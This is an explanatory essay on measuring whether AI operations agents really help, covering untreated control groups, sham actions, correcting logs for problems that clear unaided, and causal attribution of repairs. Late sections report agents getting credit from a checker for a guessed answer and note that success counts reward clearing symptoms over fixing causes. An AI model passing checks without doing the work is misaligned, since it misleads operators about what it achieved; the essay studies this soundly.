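In trials without an untreated group, both groups often improve, but this doesn't show that both treatments work, because people might have improved anyway. Kypri criticises this inference in a trial at Sweden's national alcohol helpline. Callers got either the usual telephone counselling or a new version that took less work. Six months later, 61% of the first group and 68% of the second had low-risk drinking scores, a difference that could be due to chance. The investigators concluded that the new version had achieved favourable changes similar to those of the usual counselling.

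But the trial can't show that either kind achieved anything. If 60% of callers would have cut down without any counselling, the results would look much the same. This is plausible because the investigators themselves thought that many callers had probably begun to change before they called. In an earlier study of people who scored 8 or more on the same questionnaire, Kypri and colleagues attributed about half of the change over six months to regression to the mean. Kypri doesn't claim that the helpline is useless, only that this trial can't show whether it works.

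A buyer who sees Fin's lead over Decagon can likewise tell which agent is better, but not whether either is worth running.

The Swedish investigators answered that it would be unethical to leave people who call a helpline without help. This is the strongest objection to untreated arms, and supporters of the simple count make it too. Kypri replies that it assumes the help works, which is what the trial should test. Withholding a treatment is wrong if researchers know that it works. If they don't, they are in *equipoise*, meaning genuine uncertainty about which option is better, and an untreated patient isn't known to be losing anything. For example, after population studies found that middle-ear infections typically clear up without treatment, researchers ran trials, and guidelines then recommended that doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics.

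### Doing nothing, and doing something empty

An AI agent's untreated group is a set of randomly chosen cases in which the agent takes no action for a fixed time. The equivalent of a placebo is a *sham action*, which resembles the intervention but lacks the part thought to work.

Suppose an operator randomly divides 3,000 high-memory alerts into three equal groups. In the first group, nobody does anything. In the second, a simple script restarts the service without any diagnosis. In the third, the agent investigates and does whatever it judges best. After ten minutes, 700 problems have cleared in the first group, 850 in the second and 900 in the third. The agent's net gain over doing nothing is 20 percentage points, but a routine restart achieves 15 of them, so the agent's investigation adds only 5. The operator might well run the script on every alert and use the agent only for the problems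 that remain.

Unlike a sugar pill, a restart is not inert, because it frees memory. It is a sham only with respect to the diagnosis. To learn whether restarting itself helps, the operator would have to compare the restart group with the first group. The choice of sham therefore determines which question the trial answers. An operator who only wants to know the total benefit of the agent can leave the sham out, because the active arm minus the untreated arm already gives p1 − p0.

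Shams are more useful when one AI system advises another. A monitor might interrupt a coding agent to warn it that it is editing the wrong file. If the agent then finishes the task, the warning may have helped, or the interruption alone may have made the agent check its work. Sending an empty prompt instead, such as a message telling the agent to continue, would separate these two effects. The empty prompt may itself help, because an extra turn gives a language model another chance to notice a mistake, much as the patients in the shoulder trial got physiotherapy and rest along with their sham operation. If the empty prompt does as well as the warning, the monitor's advice was unnecessary, but pausing the work may still have been worthwhile.

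### Servers have no expectations

Unlike a patient, a server can't improve because it expects treatment to work, but natural course and regression to the mean still apply because they don't depend on beliefs. *Assessment of Placebo Response in Objective and Subjective Outcome Measures* (Vollert, Cook and colleagues, 2020) examined 788 patients with rheumatoid arthritis who had received placebo injections in five trials. Their pain fell by 14 points on a 100-point scale in 12 weeks, and two blood markers of inflammation also improved by clinically meaningful amounts. The trials had admitted only people whose inflammation was above a minimum, so regression is a likely explanation. Most of the patients were also taking other medicine, and none of the trials had an untreated arm, which could have shown whether the markers would have improved without the placebo.

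The people who rate agents do have expectations, and an asthma trial by Wechsler and colleagues shows how far ratings can diverge from measurements. MDedge reports that the amount of air patients could force out in one second rose by 20.1% after a real inhaler, 7.5% after a placebo inhaler, 7.3% after sham acupuncture and 7.1% after sitting in a waiting room. When patients rated their own improvement, they put it at 50% after the real inhaler, 45% and 46% after the two shams, and 21% after the waiting room. They rated the placebo inhaler nearly as highly as the drug, although it improved their measured breathing only about as much as waiting did.

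Similarly, a customer who gets a prompt and friendly reply from a support agent may rate the service well while the refund is still missing. An engineer who reads that the agent has "mitigated" an incident may close it with less checking than usual. If a machine provides the success signal, an untreated group is enough to find the agent's net gain. If a person provides it, the operator also has to know how much of the gain reflects better ratings rather than more problems fixed. The operator can add a group that receives a sham, such as a polite acknowledgement with no answer in it. Or, more easily with tickets than with patients, someone who doesn't know which group a case was in can judge whether the problem is gone.

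People can also spoil the untreated arm. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche worried that untreated patients might look for treatment outside the trial, and very few trials had recorded whether they did. An engineer who notices an alert that nobody is handling will probably handle it. The recovery then counts towards p0, and the agent looks less useful than it is. The operator should record every such case.

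Medicine has a partial remedy in the Zelen design, in which researchers randomise patients before asking for consent. In one version, all patients join an observational study, and the researchers later offer the treatment to some of them. The others are less likely to feel deprived or to look for help elsewhere, because nobody has told them about the offer. Saueressig and colleagues note that few research questions are ethically suited to this design. It is easier to use with servers, which don't need to consent, although their customers may object to a ten-minute delay.

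Equipoise also limits which incidents belong in the trial. Everyone knows that a service with the wrong password will stay broken until someone fixes it, so an operator would learn almost nothing by withholding the agent. But the operator doesn't know whether a brief spike in memory use needs the agent, and PagerDuty's customers already choose to wait a few minutes before waking anyone for such alerts. Recording what happens during that wait would give them an untreated arm for the first few minutes of each one.

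## The case for correcting the logs already kept

Companies that would refuse to leave a customer's problem alone as an experiment have usually left some alone already, because alerts fired before the company had an agent or while the agent was waiting for an engineer to approve a restart. Supporters of this view would use those cases to estimate p0, the probability that a problem resolves without intervention, and then correct the agent's record. This approach uses existing data and doesn't require withholding help from anyone.

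### Records from before the agent

The simplest method is to look up how similar problems ended before the agent was in use. Suppose a company gets two kinds of alert. If nobody acts, 80% of traffic spikes clear within half an hour, but only 20% of stuck jobs do. Last year 80% of the alerts were spikes, so p0, the share that would clear without action, was 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. This year the company has an agent, and 70% of alerts end well, a gain of two points that hardly justifies the agent's price.

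But perhaps the company also began filtering out brief spikes this year, so they now make up only 40% of alerts. It can correct for this by working out the old recovery rate for each kind of alert, then averaging those rates in this year's proportions. That gives p0 = 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%, so the agent's gain is 26 points. The method corrects only for differences the company recorded. If this year's jobs are getting stuck for a new reason, the old rate for stuck jobs may be wrong, and the company can't detect the error from the old records.

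The mix of tasks agents work on does change in practice. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) tracked how often developers accepted agents' proposed code changes. The acceptance rate of one agent, Devin, rose even though the share of its work spent on new features, which are harder, grew by 9.8 percentage points. The raw trend may therefore understate how much Devin improved.

Baselines also become outdated when the machines change. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied Azure-Health, the Microsoft service that decides how long to wait for an unresponsive machine before rebooting it. A rule trained on early records cut downtime by 26.5% in the following period, compared with always waiting ten minutes. After a major software upgrade, the same rule cut downtime by only 8.6%, while a rule trained on complete newer records cut it by 15.5%.

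One way to allow for such changes is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in teams that got an agent with the change over the same months in teams that didn't. If the share of alerts that end well rises from 68% to 80% in teams with the agent and from 68% to 75% in the others, the agent gets credit for 5 percentage points instead of 12. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses this method to estimate how coding agents affect the speed and quality of software projects that adopted them in different months.

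The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the agent, which may be false if teams adopt agents just as they start a burst of work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that four projects made 151 commits (saved changes to their code) in the six months before they adopted an agent called OpenHands, and 752 in the months after. Commits in one project rose 103-fold. The paper rightly presents these figures only as description, since a project with almost no earlier activity may have been just getting started.

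Engineers were presumably answering the alerts before the agent was introduced, so the success rate in old records mostly measures how well engineers did. To learn what happens when nobody acts, the company has to look at the minutes before an engineer stepped in.

### How quickly problems clear

Those minutes show how fast problems go away by themselves. The simplest model gives them a half-life, as with radioactive atoms. If the half-life is h minutes, then

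share cleared unaided after t minutes = 1 − (1/2)^(t/h)

If problems have a half-life of 10 minutes and the check comes 30 minutes after the agent acts, three half-lives have passed. One eighth of the problems would remain without any intervention, so an agent that did nothing would score 87.5%.

The length of the checking window therefore largely sets the raw score. Imagine an agent that instantly fixes 60% of problems and has no effect on the rest, which go on clearing with the same half-life:

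| Minutes until the check | Would have cleared anyway (p0) | Success rate in the log (p1) | Net gain | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 72% | 42 points | 0.60 |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 0.60 |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95% | 7.5 points | 0.60 |
| 60 | 98.4% | 99.4% | 0.9 points | 0.60 |

A seller could raise this agent's success rate from 72% to 99% just by checking later. The corrected score stays at 0.60, but it is most sensitive to errors in p0 when the check is late. If p0 at 60 minutes were really 97%, the same log would give a corrected score of 0.79. If an operator can choose when to check, it is better to check early, as long as the repair has had time to work.

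Estimating the half-life takes care because engineers and automatic systems interrupt many of the slow recoveries. *Optimizing Waiting Thresholds Within A State Machine* (Pandey, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem at Microsoft, where the controller rebooted any machine that had been unhealthy for ten minutes. Statisticians call the log record for a rebooted machine *censored*, because it shows only that unaided recovery would have taken longer than ten minutes.

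Suppose 60 of 100 machines recover unaided after an average of 4 minutes, and the controller reboots the other 40 after 10 minutes. Ignoring those 40 gives 60 recoveries in 240 machine-minutes, which implies a half-life of 2.8 minutes. But the 40 machines went a combined 400 minutes without recovering. Counting those minutes gives 60 recoveries in 640 machine-minutes, and a half-life of 7.4 minutes.

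Even a careful half-life can mislead, because it assumes that a problem is equally likely to clear in the next minute however long it has lasted. Pandey and colleagues rejected this assumption for Microsoft's machines. The longer a machine had been unhealthy, the less likely it was to come back soon. They used curves that allow for this, including the Lomax distribution, in which

share still broken after t minutes = (1 + λt)^(−κ)

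where λ and κ are numbers fitted to the data. With λ at 0.1 and κ at 1, half the problems clear in the first 10 minutes, just as with the 10-minute half-life. After 30 minutes, though, 75% have cleared instead of 87.5%. And among problems that have already lasted half an hour, only 43% clear in the next half hour, whereas the half-life model would still predict 87.5%.

The choice of curve matters most where there are no data. If the controller always steps in by minute ten, any figure for minute 30 is an extrapolation, and Lécuyer and colleagues warn that the wrong curve reintroduces the bias. They also tested what happens when the log lacks long waits. For two months, Azure-Health had waited the full ten minutes every time, so the data showed what would have happened with any shorter wait. The team then hid the information that a later policy with shorter waits would have missed, and estimated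 the downtime under a new rule from the rest. The estimate was off by 9%, and adding more data of the same kind didn't reduce the error.

### Which cases the agent gets

Comparing the cases an agent handled with those it left alone doesn't remove the need for modelling, because some person or rule decided which cases the agent handled. In medicine, *confounding by indication* occurs when the reason for giving a treatment itself affects how the patient does. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* describes the problem in intensive care. Doctors give some treatments mainly to the sickest patients, who then do worse than the others, so the treatment looks harmful. The bias can also make a treatment look too good. According to *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies*, doctors often give newer therapies to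 the patients most likely to benefit, which makes the therapies look better than they are.

Both can happen with agents. A cautious company may let its new agent handle only routine password resets and brief spikes, many of which would have resolved anyway. Another company may call its agent only after an alert has lasted half an hour. By the Lomax figures above, 75% of problems clear in the first 30 minutes, so that agent handles only the quarter that last longest. Correcting its record with a p0 taken from fresh alerts would give it far too little credit.

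Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by making the cases left alone stand in for those that weren't. It comes from survey statistics. If a survey reaches one in ten villagers and one in two townspeople, each villager's answer should count ten times and each townsperson's twice. For an agent, the formula is

p0 ≈ (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / (1 − eᵢ), summed over the cases left alone

N is the total number of cases, whether or not the agent acted on them. Yᵢ is 1 if case i cleared and 0 if it didn't. eᵢ is the probability that the agent acts on a case of that kind, so 1 − eᵢ is the probability that it leaves the case alone.

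Take 500 traffic spikes and 500 stuck jobs, with the same unaided recovery rates as before. The agent acts on half the spikes and 90% of the stuck jobs:

| | Left alone | Cleared | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic spikes | 250 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Stuck jobs | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 300 | 210 | | 500 |

The unweighted recovery rate among the cases left alone is 210 out of 300, or 70%. The weighted estimate is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, which is the correct rate for this mix of cases.

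Suppose the agent succeeds with 90% of the spikes it handles and 60% of the stuck jobs. Its log records 495 successes in 700 cases, or 71%. That looks like almost no improvement on the unweighted 70%, but most of the agent's cases were stuck jobs. The operator can find p0 for the cases the agent handled by multiplying each weight by eᵢ and dividing by 700 instead of 1,000. The result is 290 out of 700, or 41%, so the agent's gain on those cases is 29 points.

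*Causal evidence in health decision making* uses logistic regression to estimate, from a case's recorded features, the probability that it got the treatment. Finding the probabilities may be easier for software, because one can often read them from the code that makes the decision, as Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues point out in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*. It is easier still to have the agent's software record the probability with each decision.

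This correction works only if the records include comparable cases that the agent left alone. If it always acts on stuck jobs, 1 − eᵢ is zero for those jobs and the formula can't be computed. If the agent acts on every case, p0 can't be estimated from its log, however long the log is. The company would have to use older records, another team's records, or the minutes before the agent acted. A log with only a few cases left alone isn't much better. If the agent leaves one stuck job in a hundred alone, 5 jobs stand in for all 500, and each one that clears raises the estimate of p0 by 10 percentage points.

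The weights also can't correct for unrecorded reasons for the agent not acting. An engineer who knows that a network fault will be over in five minutes may switch the agent off until then. The alerts left alone meanwhile would be unusually likely to clear, so the weighted estimate of p0 would be too high. The best untreated cases are those the agent missed for reasons unrelated to the problem, such as when an approval request sat for twenty minutes because the engineer was in a meeting.

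### Deoxys

Microsoft has used a method of this kind in its cloud. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses repairs for machines that have stopped responding. Each machine hosts customers' *virtual machines*, programs that behave like separate computers. Deoxys can *reboot* the machine or *redeploy*, which means moving the virtual machines to a healthy machine.

To learn which repair suits which of Microsoft's machines, Zhang and colleagues trained Deoxys on the records of 20,218 past events, in which an older set of rules had chosen the repair. They rejected choosing repairs at random because that would ignore each machine's condition and give many customers the wrong repair, harming the cloud's service and reputation. They also wanted to avoid the period of trial and error on live machines that systems such as Narya need (a later section covers Narya's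 randomised repairs).

In those records, machines that the rules redeployed generally had less downtime than machines that they rebooted. But the rules chose repairs based on diagnostic signals, so the two groups differed from the start. To separate the effect of the repair from the condition of the machine, the team used *double machine learning*. One model predicts downtime from the diagnostic signals, and another uses the same signals to predict which repair the old rules would choose. The method then subtracts each prediction from what actually happened. This leaves the part of the choice that the signals don't explain, which is the closest thing in the records to a random choice, and the amount by which downtime was longer or shorter than predicted. If machines that were unexpectedly redeployed also came back unexpectedly fast, redeploying probably helps.

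The better repair may differ from machine to machine, so Deoxys uses a *causal forest*, a large set of decision trees, to estimate the difference between the two repairs for each kind of machine. Each tree groups past events by features such as the number of virtual machines on the machine, then compares the two repairs within each group. Averaging over the trees gives an estimate for a new event, with a margin of error. Deoxys follows the old rules when the estimated difference is close to zero and the margin is wide, which happens in about 2.3% of requests.

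Redeploying looked better on average, but after the correction, the model estimated that about a quarter of events should have switched from redeploying to rebooting, more than three times the share that should have switched the other way. Zhang and colleagues explain that rebooting tends to be faster when the alarm is false, while redeploying is safer when the machine is broken.

This depends on the signals including everything that influenced both the choice of repair and the downtime. That is easier to believe here than for most agents, because software chose the past repairs using those same signals. Experienced engineers would probably have had some reasons that the log didn't record.

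Deoxys also avoids some unearned credit by waiting. Unless the diagnosis is already clear, the controller gives a silent machine a fixed time to recover before choosing a repair, so recoveries during the wait don't count as Deoxys's successes. But every machine that is still silent when the time runs out gets a repair, including any that would have come back a minute later. The records can therefore show which repair works better, but not how many machines needed one. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes an advantage of comparing two treatments in medicine, which is that both groups had a reason to be treated, so they are more alike than treated and untreated patients would be. But such a comparison leaves p0 unknown. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some machines need no repair and leave the question of when to act to future research.

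The best-known Deoxys result, that average downtime was 53% lower than with the old rules, comes from a randomised experiment, not from corrected logs. For four months in 2023, in 23 regions of Microsoft's cloud, a calculation on each machine's identification number assigned it, effectively at random, to Deoxys or the old rules. Each machine kept its assignment throughout because a bad repair can cause the next fault. The old rules handled 845 events and Deoxys handled 802. The team considered it too risky to randomise the repairs themselves, but acceptable to randomise which of two sensible policies chose them.

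The 53% comes from a controlled comparison and is good evidence that Deoxys beats the old rules. But like Fin's lead over Decagon, it doesn't show how Deoxys or the old rules compare with doing nothing.

The experiment also included a small group of machines that Microsoft always redeployed. Downtime with Deoxys was 24% lower than in that group. If average downtime under the old rules is 100, it is 47 with Deoxys and about 62 with constant redeploying, so a fixed rule achieves roughly 38 points of the 53-point reduction. This estimate is rough because the group had only 106 events. Microsoft doesn't use the rule because it takes too many spare machines.

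### Logs of language-model agents

*Off-policy evaluation* uses the records of one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. Finding p0 is a special case in which the other rule is to do nothing. Researchers have recently tried to extend these methods to language-model agents, mostly to predict how a new agent would perform before running it.

Weighting works badly for that purpose. It weights each of the old agent's runs by the probability that the new agent would have taken the same steps, divided by the probability that the old agent would. These ratios multiply at every step. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that they spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four sets of tasks, including web shopping and simulated household chores. A handful of runs then outweighs all the others. Plain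 weighting ranked the agents closer to backwards than to correctly, with an average correlation of −0.61 with their true order. The probabilities may also be unavailable, because companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal them (*OTROPE*, 2026).

Liu and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate the environment and ran the new agent inside the imitation. This gave an average correlation of 0.82, though most of the tests ranked only five versions of an agent, which differed in how often they acted at random. A correct ranking also isn't enough to estimate p0, which is an absolute level, because an imitation could rank every agent correctly and still overstate all their success rates by 20 points.

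To estimate p0, the operator usually needs only the probability that the agent would act at all, not the probability of every word it wrote. If that probability is 90%, a case left alone has a weight of 10. The weights become very large only if the agent reconsiders repeatedly. An agent that decides afresh every minute, with a 10% chance of holding back each time, leaves a problem alone for three minutes only once in a thousand cases, so each such case has a weight of 1,000.

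Another option is to rerun the model on old inputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating new text is cheap, while paying experts to grade it is expensive. This method suits questions with written answers, but it can't show whether a past outage would have ended without the agent, because nobody can rerun the outage.

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) most seriously challenges relying on logs alone. It considers people who choose among several language models for reasons that may also affect the result. For example, the difficulty of a programmer's project may influence both which coding assistant they pick and whether its fix works. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with rerunning the models on stored inputs, is enough to estimate how good each model is. The large log can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison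 is valid without it.

The proof covers single answers, not agents that work over many steps, but the same division of labour makes sense for agents. A company could randomly choose a few hundred alerts it has judged minor, leave them alone, and use its years of records to refine the estimate for each kind of alert. This gives up the promise that nobody goes without help, but only for those few hundred alerts.

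## The case for judging what the agent did

Engineers who review an outage usually want to know what broke and what fixed it, and they can often work that out without knowing how many similar outages end by themselves. Some people would judge agents the same way, giving an agent credit if it found and removed the cause of a problem, even if the problem would have gone away later.

Suppose an agent's restart ends an outage at minute 5, and falling traffic would have ended it at minute 12. The restart ended the outage, because traffic was still heavy at minute 5. But anyone who asks at minute 30 whether the agent changed the outcome will conclude that it didn't.

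### Causing a recovery that was coming anyway

Philosophers call this *preemption*, meaning one cause brings about an effect before another can. Lewis (2004) discusses a well-known example in *Causation as Influence*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy broke the bottle, although it would have broken without her, so a cause need not be necessary for its effect.

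Lewis's 1973 solution was to look for a chain of events, each depending on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins. Assassin B holds his fire when he sees A pull her trigger. The victim would have died even if A hadn't shot, because B would have fired. But once A's bullet is in the air, B has given up, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on A. An engineer who sees that an agent has taken the incident and goes back to bed is in B's position. But the method fails for Suzy, because Billy's rock is already on its way, and for the outage, because the traffic will fall whatever the agent does.

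Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle these cases by holding some other facts fixed during the test. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later proposed, those facts must stay as they actually were. An event is then a cause if it and the effect both happened and if, with some set of actual facts held fixed, the effect wouldn't have happened without it. (A further condition strips out irrelevant details, so that "lighting a match and sneezing" isn't the cause of a fire.)

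For the bottle, the fact to hold fixed is that Billy's rock never hit it, as *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains. For the outage, it is that falling traffic didn't end it:

traffic ends the outage = traffic falls, and the restart hasn't already ended the outage

outage over by minute 30 = the restart ends it, or traffic ends it

The restart caused the recovery, even though falling traffic would have ended the outage without it. If we hold fixed that traffic didn't end the outage and then remove the restart, the outage is still going at minute 30. Removing the fall in traffic changes nothing, so the fall didn't cause the recovery.

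Applying this test to a real incident requires a detailed enough log. If the log shows only that the agent restarted the service, traffic fell and the alert closed, the restart and the drop in traffic look equally responsible. Halpern and Pearl conclude that the record must include a detail that differs depending on which cause produced the outcome. After a shooting with two gunmen, that might be the side on which the bullet entered. In an outage, it could be the error rate on each machine. If errors stopped at minute 5 on the machines the agent restarted but continued until minute 12 on the others, the restart caused the earlier recovery.

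However, causing a recovery isn't the same as being useful. In Halpern and Pearl's analysis, Suzy causes the bottle to break even though, without her, it would still have been broken by the time anyone wanted to drink from it. Similarly, an agent that repairs a reporting service at 3 a.m. has caused the recovery, but it has helped nobody if the service would have recovered by itself at 4 and its first user arrives at 9.

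An agent can also affect when a recovery happens without causing the recovery. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest in which heavy April rain prevents a fire in May, and lightning then sets the trees alight in June. They say that the rain caused the fire to come in June rather than May, but didn't cause the forest to burn. Suppose a queue of messages would have emptied by itself at minute 5, but an agent pauses it to investigate, and it empties at minute 12. The agent delayed the recovery by seven minutes, but its log shows a success.

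Whether the agent caused a fix matters even when the problem would have resolved anyway, because it is evidence of what the agent can do. An agent that removes a fault that was about to clear could probably remove the same fault when it would otherwise persist. The net gain, p1 − p0, measures how much the agent helped with a particular mix of incidents, and it may be a poor guide to how much the agent will help with the next mix.

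### Undoing the repair

Doctors have a similar problem with side effects. If a patient gets a rash after starting a drug, the doctor may stop the drug to see whether the rash clears (a *dechallenge*), then restart it to see whether the rash returns (a *rechallenge*). The rash returning is much stronger evidence that the drug caused it than the rash clearing, because rashes often clear anyway but are unlikely to come back by coincidence just as the drug is restarted. Doctors avoid the rechallenge if the reaction was dangerous.

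An engineer can test a repair in much the same way, by reproducing the failure, applying the repair, then undoing it to see whether the failure returns. Suppose the failure appears by chance in one ten-minute period out of ten. If the engineer undoes the repair three times and the failure returns within ten minutes each time, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, if the periods are independent. This test works for a changed setting or a new version of the code, but not for a restart, which can't be undone.

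The failures of AI agents are harder to reproduce, because a language model may behave differently each time. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by teams of agents attempting tasks on the web. Restarting the task reproduced the failure 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Replaying the recorded run up to the faulty step, then letting the agents continue, raised this to 81%. Replay couldn't control what happened after that point. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay.

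A failure that doesn't come back may have been replaced by a different one. Nearly a third of the fresh starts didn't reproduce the original failure, yet only 6.9% of the failed tasks succeeded when the agents got three fresh starts each.

At least one of those successes was undeserved. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. After a fresh start they answered 30%, admitting that this relied on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted it. Anyone judging the mechanism would have given no credit, because the agents still couldn't read the records.

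### Waiting to see whether the problem returns

If undoing a repair is too risky, the engineer can wait to see whether the problem returns. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days, so three weeks is a sensible time to watch a repair of this kind.

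Suppose 30 of 100 repairs leave the cause in place, and those problems return on the same schedule. By day 20, about 28 will have returned, so only about 2 of the 72 repairs that still look good will fail later. A check after 24 hours, which is how long Fin waits, would presumably miss many more.

The 93.8% covers only incidents that recurred, so it doesn't show what share of all incidents recur. Chen and colleagues also counted incidents with similar root causes as recurrences, so some may have been new faults of the same kind. They note that some problems return because the service depends on an outside system that keeps failing, which is hardly the agent's fault. Three weeks without a recurrence also doesn't prove that the agent removed the cause, which may have gone away by itself.

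Counting resolved incidents favours an agent that repeatedly clears a problem over one that fixes its cause. Watching for recurrence corrects this incentive. In the email service, invalid customer settings made messages pile up 11 times in 15 days. If a single bad setting had caused all 11 pile-ups, an agent that cleared the pile each time would have logged 11 successes, while an agent that corrected the setting on the first day would have logged one.

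### Changing one step and running the rest again

When an agent fails in a test environment, researchers can rerun its work with one step changed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for each step of a failed run. A language model proposes up to three small corrections to the step. The system inserts a correction, recomputes the later steps and checks the final result. If any correction turns the failure into a success, the step gets a "causal responsibility score" of 1, and otherwise it gets 0. If several work, the system keeps the one that changes the least text.

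The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% for school mathematics, 44.5% for medical research questions, 41.2% for short Python programs and 21.9% for difficult web research.

These figures have no control, because nobody reran the later steps with the original step left in place. If such a rerun succeeded by luck just 5% of the time, three attempts at each of ten steps would produce at least one success in 79% of failed runs (1 − 0.95³⁰), and a step that didn't cause the failure would be blamed for it. Luck matters less for the Python programs, since the same code normally gets the same test result.

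The model that proposed corrections could see the right answer, though it was instructed not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues hid the answer, the share of proposals that worked fell by 21 percentage points for web research and 6 for medical questions, but didn't fall for mathematics or Python. For everything except Python, a language model predicted or graded the outcome. A manual check of 30 repairs from each kind of research question found some that weren't real, which lowers the medical repair rate to 38.4% and the web rate to 19.9%.

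The mathematics result shows how a method can get credit for fixing failures it caused. CausalFlow requires the agent to record its work in a structured format. The same model solved 1,162 of 1,319 problems when it answered directly, but only 989 when it kept the structured record. CausalFlow then repaired 173 of the failures, which brought the total back to 1,162, the same as without the method.

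Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add the missing placebo. Their agents issue refunds and adjust stock in the back office of a simulated online shop, which a program can restore to any earlier state. Another model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to the moment before that step and makes the replacement, and the original agent carries on from there, five times over. The program then does the same with the agent's own original action:

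causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

This is p1 − p0 for a single failure, estimated from ten continuations.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with replacements that led to success 55.8% of the time and a causal repair of 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though they had chosen failures that rarely cleared up. In the selection test, which restarted each run at its first irreversible action, such as a refund, only 3.5% had succeeded. Restarting at other steps evidently gave the agents a better chance to avoid their mistakes.

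In one failed run, an agent refunded a customer for late deliveries but sent an inadequate email. Seven of the models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once when it sent its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five with its original refund.

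The evidence is narrow. It comes from one simulated shop, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Replay also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as obstacles, and a live cloud service usually has all three.

### When the diagnosis and the benefit come apart

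An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still take unnecessary action. Suppose an agent correctly attributed the 3:47 memory alert to a reporting job due to finish at 4:00, then restarted the service. It would pass checks of both its diagnosis and its repair, although it should have waited for the job to finish.

The opposite also happens, as with the script that restarts services without diagnosing the problem. An operator who wants working services has no reason to deny it credit for the ones it fixes. In the Python tests, a simpler method, having the model criticise and rewrite its whole program, repaired 80.3% of failures, nearly twice CausalFlow's rate. Its larger edits made the mistake harder to locate, which matters to someone studying the agent but probably not to someone who needs the program.

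Even a successful replay doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed, so a model could get full credit for fixing the payment without noticing the skipped policy.

Judging the diagnosis itself is harder, because a judge, often another language model, has to decide whether the agent's explanation is true or merely plausible. Agreement among models is a poor guide. Canale and Soulis also ranked their 13 models by how often each picked the step that the others favoured, and this ranking correlated at only 0.43 with the ranking by causal repair, though some of the mismatch is probably noise because the scores were so close. Explaining a failure afterwards also differs from stopping it in time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points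 when it read finished runs, but 30.6 when it followed the same runs live and could step in once. So it makes sense to score diagnosis and repair separately, as the benchmark SREGym does.

Undoing a repair in a live service may hurt customers. Putting a wrong password back, for example, would break the application again. When a repair's effect is less obvious, an engineer can undo it in a test copy of the service, or leave the old setting on one machine out of twenty for an hour. If that machine recovers along with the other nineteen, the new setting probably didn't end the problem, unless the repaired machines had taken over its traffic.

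## How often problems clear without help

Whether a company needs any of these methods depends on how large p0 is. If almost no problems clear unaided, the simple count of successes is nearly right. Researchers have measured unaided recovery in cloud incidents, failed software builds and the mistakes of AI agents, with results from about 1% to 68%. Much of that variation comes from differences in which cases they could observe and what they counted as recovery.

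### Cloud incidents

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024, in services such as the one that gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Two researchers read the engineers' notes on a sample of incidents and recorded how each one ended. The researchers had already removed false alarms. In 19.7% of cases, the service recovered by itself. For example, a program might have kept retrying a failed request until it went through, or the monitoring system might have stopped detecting anything abnormal. People ended the rest, most often with an improvised fix (22.4%) or by undoing a recent change (15.2%).

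19.7% is probably too low an estimate of p0. The sample included only high-severity incidents with a detailed analysis of the cause, and engineers presumably write fewer such analyses for problems that clear within minutes. Engineers were also working on these incidents, and a recovery counted only if it came before their fix. Nobody knows how many of the other 80.3% would have recovered later without the fix.

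That gap in the evidence can matter a great deal. Suppose engineers' fixes and unaided recoveries each have a constant half-life, as in the simplest model of the checking window. Then

share that recovers unaided first = engineers' half-life / (engineers' half-life + unaided half-life)

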